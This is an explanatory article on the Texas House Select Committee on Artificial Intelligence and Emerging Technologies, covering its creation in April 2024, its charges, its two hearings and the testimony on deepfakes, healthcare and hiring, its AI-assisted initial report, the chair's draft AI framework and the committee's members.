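# The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies

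## How and why the Texas House created the committee

The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies was a temporary committee of five state representatives. Dade Phelan, then speaker of the House, created it on April 2, 2024 to study artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies before the Legislature's next regular session, which opened in January 2025. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, chaired it. Phelan gave the committee 44 days to deliver a first report. None of this required a House vote, and the Legislature was not in session at the time.

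### The Legislature, the interim and the speaker

The Texas Legislature has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, each with its own committees. Texas Policy Research, which publishes guides to the Legislature, says lawmakers do most of their work on bills in these committees. The regular session lasts only 140 days and takes place every second year. The roughly 18 months between sessions are called the interim, which Texas 2036's *Understanding interim charges in the Texas Legislature* describes as just as consequential as the session.

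No bills can pass in the interim, according to Texas Policy Research's *Interim Charges Explained in the Texas Legislature*, though they can if the governor calls a special session. Committees spend the interim working on charges, which are formal assignments to study a subject and report on it. They also hear witnesses and check how existing laws are working. The results influence which bills lawmakers file in the next session and which issues they take up first. The 88th Legislature had opened its regular session in January 2023, so by April 2024 its interim was well advanced and the 89th was about nine months away.

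The speaker decides most of what House committees do. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2023) contains the rules that members adopted on January 11, 2023, which were in force when Phelan acted. Under these rules, the speaker refers every bill to a committee, names the chair and vice-chair of each standing committee, fills the seats that are not assigned by seniority, and directs interim studies. The lieutenant governor appoints Senate committees and gives them their charges, according to the Texas Senate's *Committee Archives of the 75th through 88th Legislature*. Phelan's committee was only a House body, so he needed no one's agreement in the Senate.

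Rule 3 of the House rules lists each standing committee with its size and field. Business and Industry had nine members and covered wages, relations between employers and employees, consumer protection, and privacy and identity theft. Criminal Jurisprudence, also with nine, covered criminal law. Defense and Veterans' Affairs covered the defense of the state. AI bears on all three fields, and a bill on automated hiring would naturally have gone to one committee and a bill on faked images to another. Rule 3 does not list select committees. The speaker defines the field of each one and can include subjects that belong to several standing committees. Phelan did not give that as a reason for creating this committee, but his charge to it named employment, health care, homeland and national security, and transportation together.

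Speakers before and after Phelan also announced select committees alongside their interim charges. When Speaker Dennis Bonnen issued his charges in November 2019, he promised several select committees on "issues of extraordinary interest and concern", the Texas Association of School Administrators reported (TASA, 2019). Phelan's successor, Dustin Burrows, added three select committees when he released the charges for the interim after the 2025 session, according to TASA.

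### The proclamation of April 2, 2024

The Texas Government Code's *Special Committees* section allows either chamber to create special committees by rule or resolution. House Rule 1, Section 16(b) leaves the decision to the speaker, who may create a select committee "at any time by proclamation" (a signed document) and names its chair and vice-chair. The proclamation sets the committee's jurisdiction, authority, duties and lifespan. The committee has the powers of a standing committee except where the proclamation limits them. It exists once a copy of the proclamation goes to the chief clerk.

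Phelan's proclamation for the AI committee is dated April 2, 2024. The committee's initial report, *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024), restates its purpose as "to conduct a comprehensive review of the advancements in artificial intelligence and emerging technologies" and their economic, ethical and societal implications. The report also lists four charges, ranging from examining current uses of the technology to recommending legislation, and a deadline of May 16, 2024. Besides Capriglione, Phelan appointed Jeff Leach, Oscar Longoria, Angelia Orr and Armando Walle. Neither his announcement nor the report lists a vice-chair, although Section 16(b) requires the speaker to name one.

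The report's account of the charge does not cite Section 16(b). It also does not state what authority the committee had or when it would end, both of which a proclamation normally specifies. *Creation of House Select Committee on Educational Opportunity and Enrichment* (Phelan, 2023) shows the usual terms, for an earlier 15-member committee on schools. Phelan cited Section 16(b), gave the members the same authority and duties as a standing committee, and had the committee expire on the date the 89th Legislature convened. He also ordered an initial report "in the same manner as an interim study committee", a phrase that reappears in the AI committee's report.

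The evidence that the AI committee had the same terms is indirect, and it is stronger for authority than for duration. Section 16(b) gives a select committee the powers of a standing committee unless a clause limits them. Those powers include issuing process (legal orders such as subpoenas) and asking state agencies for help. The speaker could also have referred bills to the committee if the House had been in session. The rule sets no default duration, so an end date of January 2025 is inferred mainly from the 2023 model. That date also fits a later document, the Texas House of Representatives' *Synopsis of Proposed Changes to the House Rules of Procedure, 89th Legislature*, which listed the select committee's subject as a jurisdiction of the 88th Legislature and gave it to a new standing committee.

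Phelan's select committee was not an interim study committee under the House rules and borrowed only the reporting procedure for those committees, which is in Rule 4, Section 61. An interim study committee may include private citizens and local officials as well as legislators, and it expires when it releases its final report or when the next legislature convenes, whichever comes first. Under the reporting procedure, a majority of the members must approve a final report, and dissenters may attach statements. The report goes to an official called the committee coordinator, who sends copies to the speaker and the Legislative Reference Library and posts it on the House website. Because Phelan had asked for an *initial* report, delivering it did not end the committee, and the members wrote in May that they planned to hold further hearings.

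Forty-four days was short compared with the deadlines Phelan set for his other select committees. The education committee had 60 days for its initial report, from June 12 to August 11, 2023. A select committee on natural gas exports, which Phelan announced eight days before the AI committee, had 49 days. The AI committee first met on April 29, 17 days before its report was due. Phelan's announcement gave no reason for the date. The next regular session does not explain the date by itself, since a report in the autumn would also have reached members before the session began in January.

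The select committee received its budget on April 9, a week after Phelan's proclamation. The House's housekeeping resolution requires another committee, House Administration, to adopt committee operating budgets in a public hearing. The minutes of the Texas House Committee on House Administration (2024) show that it met from noon to 12:01 p.m. and adopted interim budgets for the natural gas and AI select committees without objection. The minutes don't list the amounts. They show that House Administration had posted notice of the meeting on March 28 and revised it on April 2, the day of the proclamation, and again on April 3.

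The committee's report and an account by Texas Policy Research both give April 2, 2024, as the date the House created the committee, and the budget minutes are consistent with it. Baker Botts' *Initial Interim Report of the Texas House Select Committee*, a short notice from the law firm, incorrectly gives the year as 2023, possibly because the 88th Legislature began that year.

### Phelan's reasons, and how others took them

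Phelan gave two reasons for creating the committee in a news release printed in NE Newsroom's *Walle appointed to important A.I. Select Committee* (2024). First, he said AI was already in use "in countless aspects of our everyday lives", including government agencies, transportation, health care and personal productivity, so it was important to understand its implications. Second, he said AI could change the world and improve how people work, but "we must first consider the consequences of its varied uses". He named data privacy and cybersecurity as concerns. He expected the committee's findings and recommendations to help ensure responsible use in both the public and private sectors.

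Phelan gave broad reasons for creating the committee and cited no accident, scandal, or bill that had failed for lack of study. He also did not mention the 2025 session in his statement, though the committee was charged with making legislative recommendations and addressed its report to the 89th Legislature. The session is best treated as a circumstance that made the timing sensible. Lawmakers who wanted an AI bill ready for January 2025 had to do the groundwork in 2024, and an interim committee was the usual way to do it.

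Phelan created the natural gas committee around the same time and with a similar structure. On January 26, 2024, President Biden had paused new approvals of liquefied natural gas exports to countries without a free trade agreement with the United States. Phelan set up the committee in response, according to the Texas House Select Committee on Protecting Texas LNG Exports' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024). He announced it on March 25, according to Port Arthur News' *Speaker Phelan creates select committee on protecting Texas LNG exports* (2024). Like the AI committee, it had five members and four charges. Its first charge was to examine under what legal authority the federal government had acted, but the other three resembled the AI committee's, moving from the effects on Texas to recommendations. Phelan also used similar wording in his statements about the two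 committees. He said it was "important we fully understand" what a long pause would mean for the state's energy sector, according to MyRGV, a Rio Grande Valley news site. Of AI, he said it was "important we understand" the implications.

The resemblance suggests that Phelan's office was working from a template that spring, which is a reason not to read much into the AI committee's size or the form of its charges. But the committees had quite different purposes. The gas committee was formed in response to a particular federal decision, and its position was clear from its name. The AI committee's subject was open-ended, and it was not set up to oppose anyone. It was charged with determining what was needed for "responsible deployment", which could mean new regulation or very little action.

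The Texas Association of Business welcomed the committee on the day it was announced. In the association's *TAB Applauds Speaker Phelan on Creation of House Select Committee* (2024), its president, Glenn Hamer, commended Phelan, called Texas a national leader in AI and technology policy, and linked advances in technology to economic growth and jobs. Shortly before the first hearing, the association's *Special Legislative Committees to Examine Critical Issues* presented the AI and gas committees together as work on matters critical to the state's economic future. The association hoped for "smart, well-informed, and forward-looking" policies that would help companies use the technology.

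Phelan emphasized the consequences of AI, including those for privacy and security, while the association emphasized opportunity. Both could support a study because it did not commit anyone to a rule. The association's praise is good evidence that organized business did not see the committee as a threat. But the association issued its statement after Phelan had acted, so the statement does not show that business had asked for the committee and is weak evidence about his reasons.

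The Fort Worth Chamber's *Artificial Intelligence Emerging as Top Issue Ahead of the 89th Legislative Session* (2024), published on April 11, came closest among the early notices to giving its own explanation for the committee. It highlighted the parts of the charge that mattered to employers, including private-sector uses and effects on employment, and said the recommendations were for the Legislature to consider in 2025. This goes slightly further than Phelan's statement, and the committee's report supports it. Other early notices kept to the official account. Audacy's *Texas House forms new committee to review the uses of artificial intelligence*, a radio news item, was based on the speaker's release. The National Law Review's *Texas House Speaker Creates Select Committee AI and Emerging Technologies* repeated the charge and added that Capriglione had led the House on technology issues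 and already co-chaired the state's AI Advisory Council, a separate body.

Reporters had read more into Phelan's education committee the year before. His proclamation for that committee mentioned opportunity for schoolchildren and requested a list of the choices open to them. Community Impact's *New Texas House committee may consider school choice during future special session* (2023) interpreted the appointments as a sign that Phelan might back a special session on public money for private schooling, a priority of Governor Greg Abbott that the House had repeatedly voted down. Reporters based that reading on an open dispute between the governor and the House. The early notices of the AI committee in April 2024 described no such dispute and attributed no hidden purpose to Phelan.

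## What the committee was asked to study, and what it did

The committee had four charges and heard 35 people on them over two hearings, on April 29 and October 1, 2024. Its initial report covers only the April hearing. The written record of the October hearing is thinner, and much of its detail comes from groups with an interest in the outcome.

### The four charges

As the Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies restated them, the charges were to:

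1. examine the current state of AI/ET (artificial intelligence and emerging technologies) and its "uses by public and private actors in modern society";
2. determine how its use affects different sectors, "including employment, healthcare, homeland and national security, and transportation";
3. identify the policy considerations "necessary to ensure the responsible deployment of AI/ET in Texas", again by public and private actors;
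4. formulate recommendations for "legislative, policy, regulatory, and remedial actions" to deal with the challenges and opportunities.

Under the charge on current uses, the committee was to describe what the technology does and who has it. Under the charge on sectors, it was to study the technology's effects on a list of sectors, but the word "including" meant it could consider others. Three of the twelve April witnesses spoke about elections, which were not on the list. The committee was also to identify what lawmakers should weigh in responsible deployment and recommend what they should do, whether by passing laws, changing agency rules or remedying harm.

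The phrase "public actors" covers government, which is also missing from the list of sectors, so the committee's remit included state agencies' use of AI tools as much as companies' use.

The charges did not define "emerging technologies", and nearly all the recorded testimony was about AI. In one exception, Peter McCaffrey of the University of Texas Medical Branch described surgeons in Switzerland who used PlayStation controllers to perform an endoscopy on a pig in Hong Kong. His testimony appears in *House AI & Emerging Technologies Interim Hearing* (2024), a set of notes by the Texas Association of Health Plans, the state's health insurance lobby.

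### The two hearings

The Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) for the committee's first hearing, on April 29, lists shortened versions of three of the four charges and omits the one on recommendations. It mentions uses by "private actors" but not public ones, and it names no sectors. The narrower wording had little effect, since an Army general and an officer of the Texas Department of Public Safety testified.

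Minutes from the Texas House of Representatives (2024) show that the hearing ran from 10:05 a.m. to 3:26 p.m. and covered six subjects: background on AI, homeland and national security, elections, dangers, cybersecurity, and a comparison of industry and advocacy views. The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) lists twelve people who testified and two who registered but did not testify. The committee had also invited online comments on a seventh subject, ethics, but nobody testified under that heading. The Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2024) contains three comments for the whole hearing, none of them on ethics, elections or security.

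The Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2024) for October 1 lists transportation, healthcare, "licensed industries", "unlicensed industries" and the charge on recommendations. It does not explain how licensed and unlicensed industries differ, but the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) gives some idea. It puts the State Securities Board, a bank and the Texas Association of Broadcasters under licensed industries, and the consulting firm Accenture and X Corp., the owner of the social network X, under unlicensed ones. The list has 24 entries for 23 people because Ben Bhatti spoke for the company Optym on transportation and for the Texas AI Association on recommendations. The minutes from the Texas House of Representatives (2024) show that this session also lasted more than five hours and ended with public testimony on transportation and on recommendations.

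| Charge | April 29 | October 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current state and uses | On the notice, for private actors only; the Army and state police also described their uses | Not on the notice; the transportation department and state medical institutions described their uses |
| Impact on sectors | On the notice without named sectors; testimony on security, elections and cybersecurity | On the notice for transportation, healthcare, licensed and unlicensed industries |
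| Responsible deployment | On the notice; industry and advocacy groups testified | Not on the notice as a separate subject |
| Recommendations | Not on the notice, though all twelve witnesses offered some | On the notice; two witnesses, with both invited and public testimony |

Employment is the first sector named in the charge, but it was the only one the committee never posted as a subject. Some April witnesses raised it anyway. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said AI hiring tools often reinforce existing biases and lead to poor choices. He wanted people who lose an opportunity because of an AI decision to be told which factors led to it. Renzo Soto of TechNet, a network of technology executives, answered members' questions about preparing students and workers for AI-related jobs.

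Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, said AI could do a significant portion of the work of programmers, lawyers, teachers and others, a much larger claim than Scherer's or Soto's. The committee held no session that would have tested it. The October headings on industries could have covered workers as well as firms, but the witness list includes no union or workers' organization.

### What witnesses said about AI in use

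Matthew Lease, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, opened the April hearing by describing a scale of AI autonomy. A weather forecast only informs people, a shopping recommendation nudges them, and a spam filter or self-driving car acts by itself. Because human control matters more as autonomy increases, Lease wanted people to review AI output in critical decisions. He also suggested that lawmakers could require developers to disclose their training data.

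Lieutenant General Richard Coffman, the Army's witness, described systems that combine views from the air and the ground to find targets, and similarly said they should never be fully autonomous. Lieutenant Steven Stone of the Department of Public Safety said AI helps investigators identify victims of child sexual abuse by matching background objects in images. Samuel Derheimer of Hart InterCivic, an Austin maker of voting equipment, said the company does not use AI in developing its voting systems because it considers the risks greater than the benefits.

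In October, Anh Selissen, chief information officer of the Texas Department of Transportation, gave the committee its most specific claims about the benefits of AI. Industry Insider's *TxDOT CIO Shares Department's AI Successes Before House Committee* reports that one program cut invoice processing from three weeks to 27 seconds, and that an incident detection system reduced secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, by 29 percent. The department also reviews each new technology for risks in its data and in the systems it must connect to. These are the department's figures for its own projects, and the article gives no comparison group for the crash figure. Still, the testimony shows that the committee heard in some detail about public uses of AI beyond security.

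Healthcare witnesses gave better evidence of how AI fails. Caroline Chung, chief data officer of MD Anderson Cancer Center, said the hospital had tested a sepsis prediction model built on patients with normal immune systems and found it inaccurate for cancer patients. Another model, for diagnosing COVID in adults' lungs, was inaccurate for children. Both examples are in the Texas Association of Health Plans notes, and they support the conclusion that a hospital has to test a model on its own patients and keep testing as its data changes.

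Ezequiel Silva, a radiologist who spoke for the Texas Medical Association, said radiologists already do such checks regularly. But not every hospital can afford them, and Nicole Lusardi of the Texas Hospital Association worried that small and rural hospitals would fall behind. Grimes (2024), a lobbyist for emergency physicians, also reported this concern to them in *Texas Legislative Update*.

### How much to regulate

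Almost everyone wanted "guardrails". The word appeared in the opening remarks in April and in written testimony for October from BSA, a software industry group, which asked for rules that were clear to companies and protected consumers (BSA, 2024). The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF's Zach Whiting Testimony Before House Artificial Intelligence Select Committee* uses it too. The term is vague, and the differences among witnesses appeared when they described the rules they had in mind.

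Soto wanted to restrict only specific high-risk uses and rely on existing law to deal with malicious actors. TechNet preferred a single federal framework or, failing that, compatible state rules. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports wanted broader rules that would require companies to audit their systems for bias, perhaps publicly, and let people opt out of AI decisions and appeal them, much as they can dispute credit reports. Brookman gave the example of a hiring algorithm that favored applicants named Jared and those who mentioned lacrosse. A law aimed only at malicious actors would not cover that bias, because it could arise without anyone intending it.

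Soto and Brookman both wanted companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and both favored testing and independent audits. They disagreed mainly about which systems the law should cover and what rights individuals should have. Brookman wanted audits to have legal force because, he said, Facebook and Uber had manipulated their systems to evade scrutiny. He also wanted protection for independent researchers who test AI products.

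Hansen made an economic argument for regulation. A company that slows down to add safeguards loses customers to one that does not, so each has a reason not to add them. Hansen said many technology companies would welcome rules that slowed all of them together. TechNet, which represented such companies at the hearing, asked for narrow rules instead. The two positions are compatible if the rules apply to every competitor, but Soto's testimony for TechNet is better evidence of what the industry was asking Texas to do.

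Some support for broader rules came from outside consumer groups. In October, Zach Whiting of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested separate obligations for AI developers, deployers and users. According to the Texas Association of Health Plans, Whiting pointed to Colorado and the European Union, which place more requirements on systems that make consequential decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. He thought Texas should also consider the European idea of unacceptable uses, such as social credit and the manipulation of behavior.

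### Penalties for deepfakes

The sharpest disagreement was about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. A 2019 Texas law, Senate Bill 751, made it a crime to distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive voters. The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $4,000.

The law did not cover a recent mailer that used still images and that a political action committee had distributed just outside the 30-day window. The Texas Tribune's *False ad depicting Dade Phelan with Nancy Pelosi could inspire new anti-deepfake* (2024) describes a fake picture on one side of Speaker Phelan hugging Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the U.S. House. The other side falsely showed him at a Democratic news conference.

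Andrew Cates, an attorney who works on campaign law, asked the committee to extend the ban to photos, sound and text. He also wanted to make the offense a third-degree felony, with two to ten years in prison, because he thought political groups fear felonies and may not know about misdemeanors. Capriglione was receptive to a wider law, reasoning that a video is just a series of images played quickly.

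Hansen thought criminal penalties might be too severe and preferred civil lawsuits by the people harmed. He also doubted that prosecutors could easily prove malicious intent. That is a serious problem for Cates's proposal, because longer sentences deter little if convictions are rare. But Cates was thinking of organized political groups with lawyers and reputations, while Hansen was thinking of scammers and foreign states. AI had made deception easy for them, and he wanted to make it harder. In a live demonstration, he had an AI tool write a phishing email based on Capriglione's LinkedIn page.

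Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, a digital civil liberties group, warned against overcriminalization, especially of parody and impersonation. Cates accepted that the law had to exempt parody, so Welch's objection is more about how to draft a ban than whether to have one. Welch also called for stronger legal protection against opaque AI systems that affect rents and jobs.

Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, gave another reason for caution. He said people were getting better at detecting false information but worse at recognizing true information. Alarm about deepfakes can add to that second problem, and it helps politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. Persily still supported labels on AI-generated political content, and the committee's summary lists a ban on deepfakes in candidate advertising among his recommendations.

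Stone wanted broader criminal law on child sexual abuse material. He explained that prosecutors need an identifiable real child under the Texas statute, which can make a wholly AI-generated image impossible to prosecute. He argued that the charge should not depend on finding a known victim. Welch's examples of overcriminalization were about expression such as parody, so they do not rebut Stone's argument.

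The election law came up again in October, when Paul Watler, testifying for the Texas Association of Broadcasters, supported extending it to audio and either lengthening or removing its time limit. He said this would help journalists report on suspected deepfakes while telling audiences that the material might not be authentic.

### Whether insurers need new rules

The health plans made the most developed case against new regulation. In a letter to the committee, the Texas Association of Health Plans (2024) argued that the Texas Department of Insurance already had the authority it needed and that new rules could duplicate or contradict existing ones. Jamie Dudensing, the association's chief executive, pointed to a Connecticut bill that would treat insurers as compliant if they followed the insurance commissioner's AI requirements.

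Much of the argument concerned prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before certain treatments. One plan had used AI to read faxed requests, which cut a full business day from a process that typically takes one to three days. AI could also speed approvals for doctors with good records. The association wrote that denials were different because Texas law allows only a doctor to decide that care is not medically necessary.

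Lusardi, speaking for the hospitals, agreed that AI could reduce this paperwork but said UnitedHealthcare and other companies had harmed patients by using it for prior authorizations. The legal requirement that a doctor make the decision does not fully address her concern, because it leaves open how far the doctor may rely on a program's suggestion. Capriglione asked Dudensing about customized insurance plans, fraud detection and whether social scoring affected coverage. Dudensing knew of no customized plans and said such scoring would be illegal.

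The one change the association requested was that lawmakers hold outside AI vendors responsible for their own compliance, since insurers often cannot inspect a vendor's proprietary system. That request weakens the claim that existing regulation is enough, at least for tools the insurer did not build.

### The initial report

KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing* reports that members' opening statements at the April hearing came from a script-writing tool and cloned voices. The committee also used AI to help produce its 50-page report. Staff ran the audio from the hearing video through a transcription service. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, then summarized the transcript, drafted a table of contents and helped organize the written testimony. Staff also queried the model for quotations and recommendations. The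 committee disclosed this use of AI near the front of the report and credited people with much of the research, editing and proofreading.

Capriglione told Pluribus News (*Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*) that the committee used AI to draft its report because he wanted to demonstrate the technology and had little time before the May 16 deadline. The first draft was "a little clunky", and the committee's clerk spent days editing it, much of that time checking quotations and recommendations against what witnesses had said. Capriglione thought using AI made the report more thorough, because the software had processed the whole hearing and "never got tired".

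The report is thorough in that sense, but its lists of recommendations are uneven. They contain 73 bullet points, including eleven for Persily and one for Scherer. Some are not recommendations. One of Persily's entries only describes AI's possible effects on democracy, and an entry for Drew Hamilton, a cybersecurity professor at Texas A&M, is just a statement that opaque systems complicate accountability. These may be left over from the machine summary, but a hurried human editor could also have produced them.

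As part of its own analysis, the committee compared the definition of an AI system in Texas law with a newer one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Texas definition requires a system to learn from the effects of its earlier actions. The newer one allows for systems that adapt little or not at all after release, so it could cover products that the Texas wording arguably misses. The committee noted that recent state laws used the newer wording but did not propose adopting it.

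The committee did not adopt the witnesses' proposals either. It wrote in the introduction that including a recommendation "does not signify endorsement". Yet it concluded that the full House should seriously consider "many of these initial recommendations" while pursuing a statewide AI framework and bills on single subjects, without identifying which ones. Since the list includes both Cates's proposed felony and Hansen's preference for civil actions, the conclusion cannot serve as a legislative program. It is better read as a request that lawmakers take the testimony seriously. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) of Capriglione's later AI bill cites testimony to the committee.

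In May, the committee therefore had not yet completed its charge to formulate recommendations. It took up that charge in October, and it had earlier said that it intended to produce further reports. The Texas House of Representatives' *Committee Interim Reports Archives* lists neither the initial report nor a second one, so a second report may exist without being listed there.

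## The chair and the four other members

Phelan put three Republicans and two Democrats on the select committee. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican chair, had spent ten weeks gathering advice on AI legislation before the committee existed. The other Republicans were Jeff Leach and Angelia Orr, and the Democrats were Oscar Longoria and Armando Walle.

### What the members brought

Phelan, in *Standing Committee Appointments by Committee*, gave the five these posts for the 88th Legislature:

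| Member | Party and district | Standing committees |
|---|---|---|
| Giovanni Capriglione | Republican, District 98 (Southlake) | Pensions, Investments and Financial Services (chair); Elections |
| Jeff Leach | Republican, District 67 (Collin County) | Judiciary and Civil Jurisprudence (chair); Criminal Jurisprudence |
| Oscar Longoria | Democrat, District 35 (Mission) | Business and Industry (chair); General Investigating; Public Education |
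| Angelia Orr | Republican, District 13 (Itasca) | Appropriations; County Affairs; House Administration |
| Armando Walle | Democrat, District 140 (including East Aldine) | Licensing and Administrative Procedures (vice-chair); Appropriations; House Administration |

Phelan did not explain his choice of members when he announced the committee, so these posts are the best guide to what each could contribute. Longoria's post matched the charges most closely, because Business and Industry handled employment and privacy. Leach's work on civil and criminal law was relevant to the April argument over deepfakes, which was partly about whether to punish them with prison or leave them to civil lawsuits.

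Walle had experience with licensed occupations and also sat on Phelan's select committee on health care reform. Orr's posts had less to do with technology, but she and Walle both served on Appropriations, which works on the state budget, and AI tools for state agencies cost money. Both also belonged to House Administration, which approved the select committee's budget.

None of the five members sat on the standing committees for transportation, homeland security or defense, although the select committee's charge included transportation and security. They had no committee work of their own on those subjects to compare with what the Army, the state police and the transportation department told them.

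With five seats, the narrowest possible majority was three to two. Phelan's 2023 select committee on education had 15 members, including Longoria, while his select committees on health care reform and on youth health and safety had 11 and nine. A small committee is easier to assemble at short notice, which mattered with a 44-day deadline, but its members cover fewer fields.

Phelan apparently never named a vice-chair. None appears in his announcement, the minutes of the two hearings or the initial report. But he did name one for each of the three larger committees: Barbara Gervin-Hawkins for education, Donna Howard for health care and Lacey Hull for youth. The lack of a vice-chair made little practical difference, because Capriglione opened and closed both of the AI committee's hearings himself.

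### What the chair controlled

A committee chair in the Texas House schedules hearings, posts the notices, presides and directs the preparation of reports. Both of this committee's notices carried Capriglione's name. The April notice went up ten days before the hearing and the October notice six days before. Each hearing ended "subject to the call of the chair", meaning Capriglione would decide when the committee met again.

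The chair and the committee's staff normally also decide whom to invite, a considerable power at these hearings because members heard mostly from invited witnesses. The April minutes from the Texas House of Representatives show invited testimony on all six subjects but public testimony only on elections, at the end. People without an invitation could register or send comments.

Capriglione also shaped the initial report, including the decision to draft it with AI. Phelan's reporting procedure required a majority to approve a report, so Capriglione needed the support of at least two of the other four members. As speaker, Phelan also set the committee's charges and deadline.

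### Capriglione's earlier work on technology

Capriglione first won his seat in 2012, according to *Giovanni Capriglione*, a profile by ATPE, a Texas educators' association. He started on committees for government efficiency and international trade, according to Ballotpedia's *Giovanni Capriglione*, and he chaired Appropriations during the 2020 interim. By 2024 he was best known for his work on technology, and GovTech's *State Rep. Giovanni Capriglione Cancels Re-election Bid* calls him the most prominent Texas legislator on the subject in recent sessions.

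The chair's main law before the select committee was the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act of 2023, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. He reused parts of it in his 2024 AI proposal, which took its list of important decisions about people, such as those on loans, housing and jobs, from the act and modeled its impact assessments for AI systems on the act's data protection assessments. He also chaired the Innovation and Technology Caucus, a group of legislators interested in technology.

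Capriglione co-chaired the state's AI Advisory Council with Senator Tan Parker. The council dealt with the state's own use of AI, and on March 21, 2024, it took testimony from four state agencies, according to the Texas Senate's *Texas AI Advisory Council Advances AI Governance* (2024). Twelve days later, Phelan made Capriglione chair of the select committee, whose charge covered both government and business. At a Dallas business conference in May, Capriglione and Parker discussed how they planned to regulate AI, according to George's *Texas lawmakers discuss regulating AI at DRC's first-ever AI conference*.

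### The stakeholder meeting of May 14, 2024

Capriglione held a public meeting on AI legislation at 1 p.m. on May 14, in an auditorium of the Capitol Extension. The Fort Worth Chamber had advertised it a month earlier as a chance for interested parties to give input. The meeting was Capriglione's own, not a committee hearing, and took place two days before the committee's report was due.

Capriglione had already issued a request for information on January 22, with answers due on March 15, according to his slides, *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024). He had received 47 responses from businesses, trade associations, consumer groups, nonprofits and academics. By his summary, the respondents agreed that regulation should concentrate on high-risk uses and that developers and deployers (the organizations that put a system to use) should have different duties. They opposed licensing and wanted a single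 agency to enforce the law. They disagreed about which uses were high-risk, whether outsiders should validate systems, and who should bear the burden of compliance.

He also listed opposition to a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the law, as a point of agreement. The slides don't break the responses down by group, so they don't show how many consumer advocates shared that view.

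Capriglione then presented a draft framework for the 2025 session. It would ban some uses outright, including social scoring, untargeted facial recognition and manipulation that circumvents a person's free will. A second tier covered systems that make, or are a controlling factor in, a "consequential decision" about someone's access to things like credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or work. Deployers of these systems would have to:

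- run a risk management program in line with the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency;
- assess the system's impact;
- notify consumers, with either an explanation of the decision or an appeal to a human;
- report any harm they discovered.

Developers of such systems would have lighter duties, mainly to state the intended uses and report harm. Makers of general-purpose models would need their own risk programs and would have to disclose details such as whether their training data included copyrighted material. Capriglione proposed extra annual safety reports for models that outperformed the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The makers would decide for themselves whether a model met that threshold and report it, which weakens a rule meant for the most powerful systems.

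Other parts of the framework favored business. Companies would get at least 30 days to fix a violation, small businesses would be exempt, and firms could test products under looser rules in a "sandbox". State law would override local rules. The law would have a single enforcer, and the slides list the attorney general and an AI commission for that role. Capriglione argued that regulatory certainty attracts investment and that Texas had to act because the federal government would not. He warned that without a comprehensive bill, smaller bills and local rules would create a patchwork.

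The framework left out government, which he assigned to the AI Advisory Council. On one slide he promised no rulemaking, but on another he proposed letting every agency that oversees occupational licenses make rules on AI. That proposal may explain why the committee's October hearing separated licensed industries from unlicensed ones.

With these slides, the chair showed the public a fairly detailed proposal two days before the committee's initial report, which endorsed no particular proposal. The slides included some ideas that witnesses also suggested. Matthew Scherer had asked at the April 29 hearing that people be told the reasons for AI decisions against them, but the request for information had closed six weeks before, so the idea may not have come from the hearing. In October, Zach Whiting recommended separate duties for developers and deployers and attention to unacceptable uses,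 supporting ideas Capriglione had presented in May.

Because Capriglione led the study, the council and the drafting, he could easily carry evidence from one to another, but the committee was not an independent check on the bill that became TRAIGA. He asked for criticism, particularly of his definitions, the impact assessments and the rules on deepfakes. He planned to circulate a first draft over the summer and a second in the fall, and to file the bill in November.

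### Attendance and the initial report

Capriglione, Longoria, Orr and Walle answered the opening roll call on April 29. Leach arrived during the first subject, the background on AI. According to the minutes, the opening remarks came before he arrived. The committee used cloned voices of all its members for those remarks, so Leach's cloned voice seems to have been played while he was absent.

Capriglione, Leach and Orr answered the roll on October 1, which was enough for a quorum. The Texas House minutes record no later arrival by the two Democrats, Longoria and Walle, and give no reason for their absence. The minutes also show that Representative Craig Goldman, who was not a member of the committee, attended. Missing one hearing is not evidence of either Democrat's views on AI, and the committee took no recorded vote on a proposal that would show them.

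All five names are on the letter that submitted the initial report in May, and the report's table of contents lists no dissenting statement. This suggests that the members accepted the report as a record of testimony, though they may not have agreed on policy.

### Where the members and Phelan went next

All five members returned for the 89th Legislature in January 2025, and so did Phelan, though no longer as speaker. The new speaker, Dustin Burrows, announced committee posts on February 13, according to the House journal. Capriglione became chair of the new Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency and joined Ways and Means, the tax committee. None of the other four moved to the efficiency committee.

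Leach kept the chair of Judiciary and Civil Jurisprudence and joined Calendars and Public Education. Orr stayed on Appropriations and moved to Culture, Recreation and Tourism. Walle remained on Appropriations and Licensing but was no longer Licensing's vice-chair.

Longoria lost his position as chair of Business and Industry, which was not among the 2025 committees. Republicans had also barred Democrats from chairing committees, a dispute that The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Democrats already angling to be the next House speaker* (2026) describes. Longoria could still lead a subcommittee, and Burrows gave him the one on the workforce. Its subject was close to employment, the first sector named in the select committee's charge, on which the select committee had held no session.

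Capriglione is leaving the House. In June 2025 he said he would run again, but in July he said he would not, and that he would serve out his seventh term, which ends in January 2027. He had just had his most productive session on technology. By GovTech's count, the governor signed five technology bills that he wrote or co-wrote, including House Bill 150, which set up the Texas Cyber Command.

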